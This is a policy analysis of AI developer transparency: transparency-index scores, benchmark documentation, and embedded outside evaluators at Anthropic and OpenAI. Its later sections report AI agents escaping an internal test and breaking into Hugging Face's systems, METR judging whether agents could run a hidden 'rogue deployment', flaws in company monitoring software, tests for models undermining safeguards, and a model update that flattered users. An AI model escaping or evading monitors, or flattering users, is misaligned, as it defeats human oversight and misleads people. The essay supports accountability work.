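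| Company | Score in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Who wrote the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer | 72 | +16 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Fell by less than 10 | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | Researchers |
| Google | 41 | −6 | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | Company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | New | Researchers |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | Company |
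| Alibaba | 26 | New | Researchers |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 | Researchers |
| Midjourney | 14 | New | Researchers |
| xAI | 14 | New | Researchers |

IBM's 95 is the highest score in any edition. IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which want to know what they are buying because they take on some of the risk when they build products on its models. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) average 68, while the seven that serve both businesses and the public average 30. Whether a company releases its models' weights is a poorer guide to how much it discloses. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all released the weights of their flagship models but scored below the overall average.

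### Points for filtering and for risk tests

Three of the indicators concern data processing, which includes filtering. A company earns points for disclosing its methods, the purpose of each, and how it carried them out. IBM earned all three points, while Anthropic earned none. Anthropic's only points for training inputs came from questions about how it acquired data.

The published definitions of the 100 indicators don't require a company to disclose how much text a filter removed, how often the filter was wrong, or how the model compared with one trained without the filter. A company could therefore get full marks without disclosing much of what *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, reports about its filter.

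Companies scored worse on disclosing the size and make-up of their data, earning 15% of the points on average. Eight companies earned none. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, although journalists have reported many licensing deals between AI companies and publishers.

The results for testing are more varied:

| Disclosure | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests, published at release | 12 |
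| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| Overlap between the training data and the test questions | 0 |
| List of risks the company considered | 9 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| Names of outside bodies hired to test for risks | 5 |
| Tests of how well the safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the safeguard tests | 0 |
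| Thresholds for unacceptable risk | 7 |

AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI earned the point for risk tests. Google did not, although it published test results for Gemini 2.5 Pro that Reed and colleagues later checked against STREAM. The timing may explain this, because a company earns the point only if it publishes the results when it releases the model.

The zero for overlap means that no company, including IBM, adequately disclosed how much its test questions had contaminated its training data. This is a serious omission because 12 of the 13 companies published capability scores that contamination could have inflated. Wan and colleagues suggest that capability and risk results differ for a commercial reason, because good capability scores help sell a model while evidence of risk may help someone sue the company.

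Only IBM earned the point for repeatable risk tests, but its tests were easier to publish than most of those discussed so far. They covered explicit content, deception, discrimination, violence and similar harms. Publishing the code and prompts for a test of pathogen design might give real help to an attacker. The Index withholds the point whether the unpublished test is harmless or dangerous, so a missing point for reproducibility isn't always a failing. The point for publishing results doesn't depend on the quality of the test, so a developer could earn it with a benchmark of only 33 questions.

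### Why the average fell from 58 to 40

The average transparency score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. Stanford University (2025) warns that the criteria changed between 2024 and 2025, but the change in the list of companies had a larger effect on the average.

Nine companies appear in both editions. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), AI21 Labs' score fell by less than ten points. Combined with the changes in the table, this means the nine companies' scores fell by no more than about six points on average, to 49 in 2025. The four newcomers averaged 21.5, which lowered the overall average by about another eight points. The remaining drop of roughly three points comes from the departure of five companies whose 2024 average was higher than that of the nine that stayed.

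Even the smaller fall is hard to interpret, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Fifty-five were new, and the researchers made the other 36 by rewriting, splitting or merging old ones. Some indicators became stricter. A company could once earn a point by describing its model as capable of "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. A company that claims outsiders can repeat its tests also has to publish the code and prompts.

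Other indicators became easier to meet. A company now has to name only its five largest sources for each kind of data. It can also earn a point for information it doesn't have, such as the electricity used by a rented data centre, if it names the company that does have it. The net effect of all these changes is unknown, because nobody seems to have scored the 2024 disclosures by the 2025 rules.

The way the researchers gathered information also changed. In 2024 every company wrote its own report, and many disclosed information in it for the first time, which accounts for much of that year's rise. In 2025 the researchers had to write the reports for Anthropic and Mistral. Companies that wrote their own reports scored 54 on average, and the others scored 25.

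That gap is partly an effect of the method, since researchers can't find information that companies haven't published. The gap was much smaller on six indicators that depend on public material, such as a change log or terms of use. On those, companies that wrote reports scored 4.6 points and those that didn't scored 3.5. The companies without reports were probably less open in general, but by less than their total scores suggest.

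The most convincing evidence of a real decline comes from comparing each company's disclosures from year to year. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 (1.2 trillion tokens) but withheld it in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider. Meta published a long technical report for Llama 2 but none for Llama 4. Mistral's score fell 37 points, partly because the company changed strategy and its 2025 flagship, unlike the one in the earlier edition, was not an open-weight model. These examples show that several important developers became more secretive, but not that the industry as a whole became 17 points more secretive.

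The December 2025 edition still appears to be the latest. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) later published *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* in a journal, but it covers the same edition. They had matched some indicators to the EU's template for training data and expected the law to raise scores from 2026. The vague summaries that many large developers have since published make a big improvement less likely.

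### Following a score to its source

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) addresses individual test scores, such as 62% on a virology test. A company's total transparency score can't tell a reader whether such a result is meaningful. The paper combines descriptions of benchmarks, results of individual test runs, and basic facts about models. Its database covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations.

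The test results come from Every Eval Ever, a shared format and public collection for evaluation data. As IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* explains, each record has four parts: who produced the result, which model they tested, what settings they used, and how to interpret the score. (EvalCards, an earlier proposal with a confusingly similar name, is a reporting format without a database behind it.)

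Published scores usually come with only the names of the model and the benchmark. Reuel and colleagues replace the benchmark's name with a path of five levels. Their example is the claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems.

| Level | Meaning | In the GPT-5 example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Related benchmarks that measure the same thing or share an origin | MATH |
| Composite | A named collection that combines several benchmarks, if there is one | Artificial Analysis |
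| Benchmark | One test with its own questions and scoring method | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of the benchmark | Advanced mathematics |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

With the full path, a reader can see that the score comes from MATH-500, a small subset of the MATH problems, and shouldn't be compared with a score on all of MATH. Giving the full path also separates a model's results on Python from its results on other programming languages, or its results on different categories of harm within a safety benchmark.

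Each record also carries four signals, which Reuel and colleagues chose after reviewing 52 papers and interviewing evaluators, engineers and policy staff.

| Signal | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the record includes the basic settings needed to rerun the test | Ignores hardware and some sources of randomness |
| Completeness | How many of 28 fields about the benchmark and its results contain information | A complete record can describe a bad test |
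| Provenance | Whether the developer or someone else reported the score, and what risks the benchmark carries | Relies on reporters to state their own relationship with the developer |
| Comparability | Whether scores from different setups or reporters differ by more than 5% | Takes no account of chance |

Researchers can see exactly which settings are missing, while other readers get a plain sentence, such as a warning that nobody has documented how the testers prompted the model. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) similarly recommend that AI disclosure in general start with who will read it and what decisions it might inform. Both have ties to Partnership on AI, which publishes its own recommendations on disclosure. Their advice still fits this case well. An official deciding whether to trust a score probably doesn't need to see the temperature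 setting, but does need to know that the test is harder to repeat when that setting is missing.

### What the three percentages count

Reuel and colleagues report three striking percentages, each with a different denominator.

| Finding | Number | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one basic reproducibility field is missing | 48,698 | 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric path | 96.5% |
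| Only one party has reported a result | About 49,000 | 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark | 98.2% |
| Scores differ by more than 5% | 94 | 181 groups in which several organisations reported the same metric | 51.9% |

The only two basic reproducibility fields for an ordinary benchmark are temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. Temperature was missing from 93.9% of the combinations and maximum length from 95.6%. Tests of agents, in which a model carries out a series of actions, also need details such as the evaluation plan and its limits, both of which were missing every time.

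These figures describe only the records in the database, not everything developers have published. Much of the data comes from leaderboards and automatic conversions, so a temperature that a company reports in a long PDF presumably counts as missing if nobody copies it into the record. People who use the database still lack that information, but some developers may have been more open than the 96.5% figure suggests.

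Developers' own results were less well documented than those from outside parties. The database holds results from both for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. On average, the developers' records had none of the basic fields filled in, and the outside parties' records had only 16.6% filled in. This sample is too small and unusual to represent the whole industry.

The single reporter behind a result in the 98.2% is often an outside body, such as a leaderboard, rather than the developer. Such a result is independent of the developer, but nobody else has checked it. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks, 12.5% on general ones and 0.8% on safety ones. The safety figure is surprisingly low given how much developers rely on their own safety tests, but many of those tests are private and probably don't appear in a collection built mainly from public benchmarks.

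Reuel and colleagues report disagreement in 51.9% of the 181 groups where several organisations reported the same metric. They also report that 7.2% of the pairs with several reporting parties, or about 65 of some 900, diverged by more than 5%. Most of those pairs probably didn't include two scores on the same metric, so there was nothing to compare. The 51.9% doesn't mean that half of all published scores are wrong, because the 181 groups are a tiny part of the database and organisations may be more likely to repeat a test when they doubt the original score.

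A fixed threshold also doesn't adjust for test length. If the threshold is five percentage points, a difference of two correct answers between runs would exceed it on a 33-question test, but on a 1,000-question test the difference would have to be more than 50. Some of the 94 disagreements may therefore be due to chance, particularly on short tests.

Reuel and colleagues also found that the typical benchmark had information in only 10.7% of the 28 fields, or about three. This figure only partly measures how well creators documented their benchmarks, because many of the fields come from automatically generated descriptions, which existed for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. The other two-thirds were bound to score badly, even if their creators had documented them well elsewhere. At least one field, which records whether a benchmark is still in use, depends on voluntary answers and was empty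 for every benchmark.

### Same model, same benchmark, different score

IBM Research describes a case in which Hugging Face researchers found conflicting scores for the same LLaMA model on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. After a long investigation, they traced the difference to the harness, the software that gives the model the questions and grades its answers. More than two dozen harnesses are in use, and scores on what looks like the same test can differ by as much as 20 percentage points.

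A single setting can change a model's score, as an invented example shows. Two laboratories give the same model the same 500 mathematics problems and use the same scoring rule. The first lets the model write up to 32,000 tokens per answer, and it solves 450 problems, or 90%. The second sets the limit at 2,000 tokens. The model reaches that limit before giving a final answer on 60 problems it would otherwise have solved, so it solves 390, or 78%.

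| | First laboratory | Second laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Model, questions and metric | Same | Same |
| Maximum length of an answer | 32,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
| Correct answers | 450 of 500 | 390 of 500 |
| Score | 90% | 78% |

Both scores are accurate, but the 90% is relevant to someone worried about what the model could do at its best, and the 78% to a customer who needs short, cheap answers. The five-level path wouldn't distinguish the two scores, because all five levels match. The comparability signal would flag the 12-point gap, but could attribute it to the length limit only if both laboratories had recorded their limits. If they hadn't, readers might conclude that one laboratory had made a mistake. A rival that scored 85% with a generous limit could also compare its score with the 78% and claim to have the better model.

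### The same information under 97 headings

Settings are harder to find and compare when documents use different names for the same kind of section. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined documents for five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, and found 947 different section names, or about nine for every document. Information on how to use a model appeared under 97 names, evaluation under 52, training under 38 and licences under eight.

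Different headings make it harder to compare many documents, though they don't make a document less informative for someone who reads it from start to finish. If a regulator wants to know how 100 developers tested for cyber risk, a program that searches for a section called "Evaluation" will miss many of the results. Somebody has to read every document or build software to identify headings that probably mean the same thing. Both methods take time and introduce errors.

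Mamirov and colleagues recommend 20 to 30 standard fields and a version of each model report in JSON, a text format that labels each piece of information so that programs can read it. A developer could keep its own headings in the version people read, while the JSON version would always use the same label for a given item, such as the number of test questions.

They also built an automated scorecard. It searches the web for information about each model, and three language models then vote on whether each item is detailed, merely mentioned or absent. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3. Descriptions of deceptive behaviour lost the most points, about three-quarters of those available.

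The low cost is impressive, but the total depends heavily on the scorer's choices. Mamirov and colleagues gave xAI around 80%, while the Index gave it 14 out of 100. Mamirov and colleagues considered a later Grok model and gave 45% of the marks to safety tests and critical risks, the main subjects of xAI's model card. The Index gives 70 of its 100 points to what goes into a model and what happens after release. Neither score is necessarily wrong, but customers would get very different impressions of xAI depending on which one they saw.

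Some of the scorecard's weights are also odd. Red-teaming results count for 1% of the total, while a description of the model's architecture counts for 4%. Mamirov and colleagues don't report checking the language models' votes against human judgements. Wan and colleagues did compare their AI agent with human researchers at gathering information about six companies. On average, the agent found extra information on 13 indicators per company and missed information on eight. It also returned irrelevant material that looked useful, so people still had to check what it found.

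### Do checklists reward form and burden small developers?

A developer can raise its score by learning what the scorers want. Almost all of IBM's answers to the Index follow the format of the researchers' sample answers. This isn't evidence of cheating, since the shared format makes answers easier to compare and IBM did disclose more than any other company. But a company can also gain points without telling readers much. The company Writer earned full marks for usage data, apparently in part by explaining that it lacks the information because its customers run the products. STREAM has a similar weakness because it gives developers credit for admitting that they skipped a step.

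Mamirov and colleagues accept that companies might write their reports to raise their scores, but reply that their scorecard gives less credit for superficial statements and that comparisons with other companies or earlier years would expose selective disclosure. These are reasonable safeguards against empty text, but they don't help when a detailed statement is false, because the scorers check documents and not the tests or data behind them. The grades for EU data summaries have the same limitation.

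The complaint about the work involved has some support. The Index gave companies four weeks to answer 100 questions, with up to two more weeks on request, and one company declined because its team was too busy. Reuel and colleagues argue that such forms duplicate work developers have already done for their model cards, and that developers have been slow to adopt them.

Start-ups scored about as well as established firms on the Index, so the results don't suggest that only the biggest companies have the resources to disclose. Writer and AI21 Labs, both start-ups, came second and third, ahead of Google, Amazon and Meta. On the final scores, the six established firms average 41 and the seven start-ups average 40. (Wan and colleagues report a gap of about 11 points, but their average for established firms matches the scores only if xAI is left out.) But these start-ups are well funded, and the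 Index excludes universities and non-profit groups, so we can't tell from it how hard the form would be for a team of five.

The companies mostly give secrecy as their reason for not disclosing information. Anthropic cited competitive advantage and intellectual property in the same sentence for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google gave more specific reasons, including the risk that someone who knew its data sources could plant harmful text in them. That risk is a fair reason to withhold a list of websites, but not the share of documents that a filter removed.

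Machine-readable records could reduce the work considerably. Every Eval Ever has tools that automatically convert results from three common harnesses and several leaderboards, so a small team that already uses one of these harnesses wouldn't have to enter the same details by hand. The format also accepts incomplete records. IBM Research estimates that repeating the tests behind the collection's summary results could cost up to $370,000, so a developer that can't afford to test every rival model could reuse existing results. Jan Batzner, who co-leads the project, expects small providers to benefit most from better records. That is plausible, but the project hasn't yet shown it.

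A converter can copy only what the testing software recorded, so a person still has to write down why a developer chose a particular risk threshold, how it recruited the experts for a human baseline, and why it trusted one test over another. The formats work best for ordinary text benchmarks and only partly support tests that involve images, human preferences or several agents. Neither project offers fields for a training data filter's threshold or error rates.

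Records are better than prose mainly because they make omissions easier to see. A reader could finish a 300-page system card without noticing that it gives no length limit for one test, while a program can find every blank field in a database within seconds. Every Eval Ever also keeps conflicting results visible side by side, and nobody can quietly replace an old one. But a blank field alone doesn't show whether the developer kept the setting secret, forgot to record it or published it somewhere else.

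## Evaluators inside the laboratories and their right to publish

An evaluator working in a developer's office could ask why the developer left something out, which a blank field in a public database doesn't show. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work on their premises, read internal records and question staff. These evaluators learned things that no model report discloses, but how much they could share depended on terms they had negotiated with the company they were assessing.

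### What METR saw

In May 2026, METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, about the AI agents that companies use internally. METR examined whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which they keep running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but couldn't hide a large one from an active company investigation.

METR reached this conclusion partly from private information. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, told it how their staff used agents, and privately reported some incidents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) adds that the four companies answered a detailed questionnaire from METR, which brought out information missing from their public documents. METR also wrote a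 private report for each company, according to its law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026). Companies usually publish a system card when they release a model, but METR's assessment also covered models that only the companies' staff could use.

One METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic, testing part of the software that monitors the company's agents. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of an AI developer, meaning that an outsider gets access like an employee's. The researcher found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic hadn't known about, and Anthropic fixed one within a day. METR thought some of them would have been very hard to notice without knowing the company's systems. The assessment covered only part of the monitoring software, so it can't show that the rest is sound.

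METR didn't need approval from any of the four companies to publish the Frontier Risk Report. But Charnock and colleagues point out that the public version leaves out some supporting context without marking each omission. When a claim has little published support, readers therefore can't tell whether METR had private evidence for it or relied mostly on judgement.

### Who could redact and who could block

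METR later worked twice at OpenAI with Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI. They first investigated a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They then tested OpenAI's own monitoring, as The Straits Times reported in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

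| Assessment | Access | Company's control over publication | What the public didn't get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | Internal models and private answers from four companies, three weeks inside Anthropic | No approval needed | Some supporting context |
| Hugging Face investigation | Six days at OpenAI, but no chance to query the model or examine infrastructure data directly | OpenAI could redact any private information beyond an agreed description of the scope and terms | Redacted details, and the evaluators' prompts and code |
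| Test of OpenAI's monitoring | Three weeks with internal code, documents and some technical staff | OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose the redactions | All but a broad summary of a 61-page report |

The evaluators had deeper access in the monitoring test than in the Hugging Face investigation, but published much less. That fits the theory that companies give evaluators more access when the companies control what gets published. Still, three cases are too few to establish this, and METR spent three weeks inside Anthropic without giving anyone a veto over the Frontier Risk Report.

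Readers of the monitoring summary also have to take OpenAI's word for the repairs. The company told the evaluators that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood said they hadn't verified this.

### A narrow right to redact

Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The developer would see each report first and could correct factual errors and remove sensitive information, but couldn't remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable. The evaluators would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction was material to their conclusions. The developer would then publish its own response, with a timetable for the recommendations it accepted and reasons for rejecting the others.

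Suppose an evaluator finds that a company's monitors cover only 60% of its agents' activity. Under these rules, the company could remove the name of a logging system, and the evaluator would write that the cut didn't affect the conclusion. If the company also removed the list of unmonitored activities, the evaluator would warn readers that they couldn't judge how serious the gap was. This warning reveals no secrets, so a company would need a very good reason to forbid it.

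The proposal depends on how narrowly the company reads "sensitive". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested similar limits, under which a developer could remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party. Almost any bad news about a product is commercially sensitive, so the ban on removing unfavourable findings has to override that category. Someone also has to settle disputes. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing unresolved disagreements alongside the findings, so readers could at least see what was disputed.

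They also considered an exit clause, under which the developer could block the findings but would have to let the evaluators disclose the purpose and dates of their visit. More companies might agree to host evaluators on these terms. But a company could then suppress the reports people most needed to see, and some readers would take the mere announcement of a review as a sign that the evaluators had found no problems. Charnock and colleagues conclude that evaluators need a guarantee that developers can't block their findings.

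### The Canadian guidance

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), sets out the Canadian AI Safety Institute's advice. It recommends that evaluators be as open as possible by default. At a minimum, they should disclose the test's purpose and the uses it applies to, the method, the model's version and settings, the result's limits and statistical uncertainty, and any conflicts of interest.

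The guidance lists three kinds of material to withhold: dangerous content in test questions, attack methods that could help criminals, and questions that might contaminate later models' training data. Evaluators who withhold a dataset should still describe how they made and checked it, perhaps with invented examples. They can also give different amounts of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as government institutes, and to the developer, which may need everything to fix a problem.

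Commercial secrecy isn't one of the three. ISED wrote the guidance for all evaluators, many of whom test models from outside and never see a trade secret. An evaluator working inside OpenAI will see many, and the guidance doesn't explain what to do when the developer wants something removed and the evaluator disagrees. Charnock and colleagues propose ways to handle such disagreements.

### The September promises and what followed

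On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting an outside team of evaluators with "ongoing access". They would have desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's risk assessors. The same day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

Six days later, Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). It said that a team led by Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would test models and safeguards, follow decisions about training and speak directly to employees. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic admitted that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. The deal isn't exclusive, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves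 fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic promised to name other evaluators within weeks. By late November, Accenture's team did not seem to have published any findings.

METR has continued to review Anthropic's risk reports. It lists two reviews of sections of the August report, one from 20 October on misalignment and one from 5 November on automated research.

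OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, will examine whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their own safeguards. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run and plans another test of its monitoring. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the non-profit Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

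Apollo has disclosed its terms in the most detail. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) states that six Apollo staff would work at OpenAI for four months and that Apollo had the right to describe publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but cannot ask for removals because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. These terms are close to what Charnock and colleagues proposed. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes Apollo's terms at length.

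Apollo has much less freedom to publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's staff. It can't publish anything based on a conversation unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. Under STREAM, by contrast, the outside body does the attesting. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team ignored alerts for a whole weekend. If Apollo can confirm this from the logs, it can report it. If nobody kept logs, Apollo needs OpenAI's attestation. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may still disclose that the company declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from mistakes and gossip, but it works least well where written records are poor, which is where an engineer's account matters most.

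Critics quickly compared the programme with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees who aren't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist for embedded assessments, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

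Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. He seems right, since assessors who need permission to talk to most staff hardly have employee-like access. But he thinks it plausible that OpenAI has met a weaker promise, made in a voluntary White House accord on 29 September, to have outsiders assess its safety controls.

### Should the evidence be public?

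In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is premature to talk of "auditing" AI companies. An auditor compares a company's claims with a standard, but researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and the companies' claims about this are too vague to prove or disprove. She therefore wants outside investigators to work like scientists, testing hypotheses about risk and publishing as much of the evidence as they can.

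She expects three benefits. Companies could copy each other's methods and find out whether they work. They rarely share such details privately, for social and legal reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving fast, could join the debate about standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with choosing a lenient one.

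Cotra, who worked on the Hugging Face investigation, thinks a careful reader of the report can interpret the incident about as well as she can. She may be too optimistic, since OpenAI could redact almost any private detail, but METR did publish its methods and explain the significance of the redactions. Cotra accepts that trade secrets and limited staff time make complete openness impossible.

One argument for confidential review is that a company is more likely to show evaluators its training data, unfinished models and internal controls if it knows they won't be published. Evaluators may need that access to find problems that arise before a model is finished. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in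 development.

Security is a good reason for some of this secrecy, because someone could exploit a flaw in a monitor if an evaluator described it publicly before the company fixed it. But this mostly justifies delaying publication, which OpenAI's programme allows for with "responsible disclosure periods".

Trade secrets last longer, and Reuters has reported that companies fear evaluators will take proprietary information to rivals. Charnock and colleagues argue that on-site work reduces this risk, because evaluators can use company laptops that never leave the building. They take more seriously the fear that documents shared with an evaluator, such as board minutes, could become evidence in a lawsuit. A company might respond by sharing fewer documents or writing less down.

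Confidential inspection works in other industries. Charnock and colleagues mention the US nuclear regulator, which stations at least two inspectors at every plant, and the US bank examiners who work permanently inside the largest banks. The public sees little of what bank examiners find, but can rely on their judgement because they apply established rules and work for a government that can punish a bank. Evaluators at AI companies don't yet have established rules or that kind of government backing, so Cotra's argument is more convincing for AI than for banking. She could still accept confidential review of details that would help an attacker, as long as the evidence for the main conclusions was public.

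### Conflicts of interest

According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic said it would fund Accenture's work directly, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Accenture has a second reason to keep Anthropic happy. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety* reports that the firm set up a group of 30,000 people to be trained on Claude so they could help its clients use AI. On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter calling for evaluators without "other significant commercial business" with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture doesn't meet.

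METR takes no money from AI companies but has other ties to them. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes METR's disclosure that free use of the companies' products and access to unreleased models encourage "a cordial relationship". METR also shares a research centre with some AI company employees, and some of its staff have close friends or partners at the companies. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, has questioned METR's independence. METR disclosed many of these ties itself, whereas Anthropic and Accenture didn't address their potential conflict of interest in their press releases.

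Charnock and colleagues suggest disclosing such ties, rotating evaluators between reviews, and making them wait before joining a company they assessed or one of its competitors. OpenAI's programme includes conflict disclosures and waiting periods. Stricter rules would be hard to apply because only a few dozen organisations do this work, and most people with the right skills have had dealings with the companies. With rotation, each new evaluator also has to learn the systems from the beginning.

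Even an evaluator with no financial ties to the company depends on it for access. SecureBio agreed to test GPT-6 Astra in five working days before the model's release but was given only four. It disclosed this under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, which advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 working days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies have all the bargaining power and that only legally required evaluations would change this.

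### What companies choose to show

An honest evaluator can still reach the wrong conclusion if the company chooses the evidence. Suppose a company knows of 40 incidents, and its monitors caught 30 of them promptly. If the company shows an evaluator 20 of those 30, the monitors will appear never to fail. If the evaluator picks 20 at random from all 40, about five will be incidents the monitors failed to catch promptly. The company can make a biased selection without anyone lying, since staff may remember the incidents they handled well or have better records of them.

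The Frontier Risk Report relied partly on this kind of self-reporting, including questionnaire answers and incidents companies chose to share. METR also used the companies' statements that they hadn't intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. Such a statement can be true and still leave out accidents like the training errors Anthropic disclosed for Mythos 5.

Timing introduces another bias. Charnock and colleagues warn that a company that can choose when to invite evaluators may do so when it expects good news. Staff may also censor themselves when an outsider is in the room. The proposed remedies are continuous access, some unannounced visits, and checking interviews against logs and direct tests. Evaluators should also get any relevant information they request unless the company gives a specific reason for refusing. If evaluators published how many requests the company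 refused and on what subjects, readers would have some idea of what the evaluators had not seen.

### What a conclusion is worth without its evidence

An evaluator's favourable conclusion based on private evidence is useful only if the evaluator would probably have objected to an unsound safety argument. Suppose a reader thinks a company's argument has a 50% chance of being sound. If a demanding evaluator with good access approves 90% of sound arguments and 30% of unsound ones, its approval raises that probability to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. If a lenient evaluator, or one who saw very little, approves 90% of sound arguments and 80% of unsound ones, its approval raises the probability only to 53%.

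Criticism is more informative than approval. The lenient evaluator rejects 20% of unsound arguments and 10% of sound ones, so an argument it rejects is 67% likely to be unsound. This is why METR's and Redwood's reports of flaws at OpenAI are fairly convincing even without the full report. OpenAI also confirmed the flaws, in effect, by announcing that it had patched them.

Readers can partly check the argument themselves if they have the evidence. Otherwise they have to guess what kind of evaluator they are dealing with, which requires knowing what the evaluator saw, what the company refused to show, who paid, and whether the redactions mattered.

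METR reviewed one conclusion of Anthropic's February risk report, that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic gave METR private material, including a draft of an internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark every place in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* where private evidence had influenced its opinion. Anthropic didn't ask METR to comment on any specific redactions, yet METR found that the risk report relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see. Anthropic didn't need to redact evidence it had never included in the report, so an evaluator's statement about redactions should also cover omitted evidence.

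## Late and missing reports, and the laws that require them

An outside evaluator can point out what a model report omits only if the developer publishes it. In spring 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published any safety results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no system card. Both companies had promised to publish reports on their important models, but the promise was voluntary and set no deadline.

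California now requires developers of the largest models to publish a report by the day of release, and New York and Illinois will do the same from January 2027. The European Union asks for a more detailed report, mostly for its regulator. Whether the state laws would have covered the two 2025 releases depends on how much computing power went into training, which neither company disclosed. None of the rules specifies test methods in enough detail to make two companies' results comparable.

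### Two releases in spring 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a first model card about three weeks later. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* points out that in the meantime, outsiders couldn't tell whether Google had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. Google said the release was an experimental version and that a model card would follow when the model became generally available. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April and said it wouldn't publish a separate system card because GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model.

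Both companies had promised the Biden White House that they would "publish reports for all new significant model public releases". That wording doesn't specify when a report is due or which models are significant, so Google could argue that it had kept its promise, and OpenAI could argue that the promise didn't apply. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, accepts that Google may not have broken its commitment but still finds the delay concerning. It argues that without binding rules, transparency is the only real check on these companies. Outside experts can also catch mistakes that companies miss. OpenAI's tests, for example, didn't detect that an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter its users.

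Google's explanation is weak because subscribers could already use the experimental version, including any dangerous abilities it had. Google therefore had reason to publish at least a provisional report. OpenAI's explanation is better in principle, since a model no more capable than those already tested adds little risk. But OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as better than GPT-4o at coding, and readers had to trust that the improvement didn't extend to anything dangerous. A short comparison of the two models on tests of dangerous capabilities would have shown whether it did.

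### What the rules require

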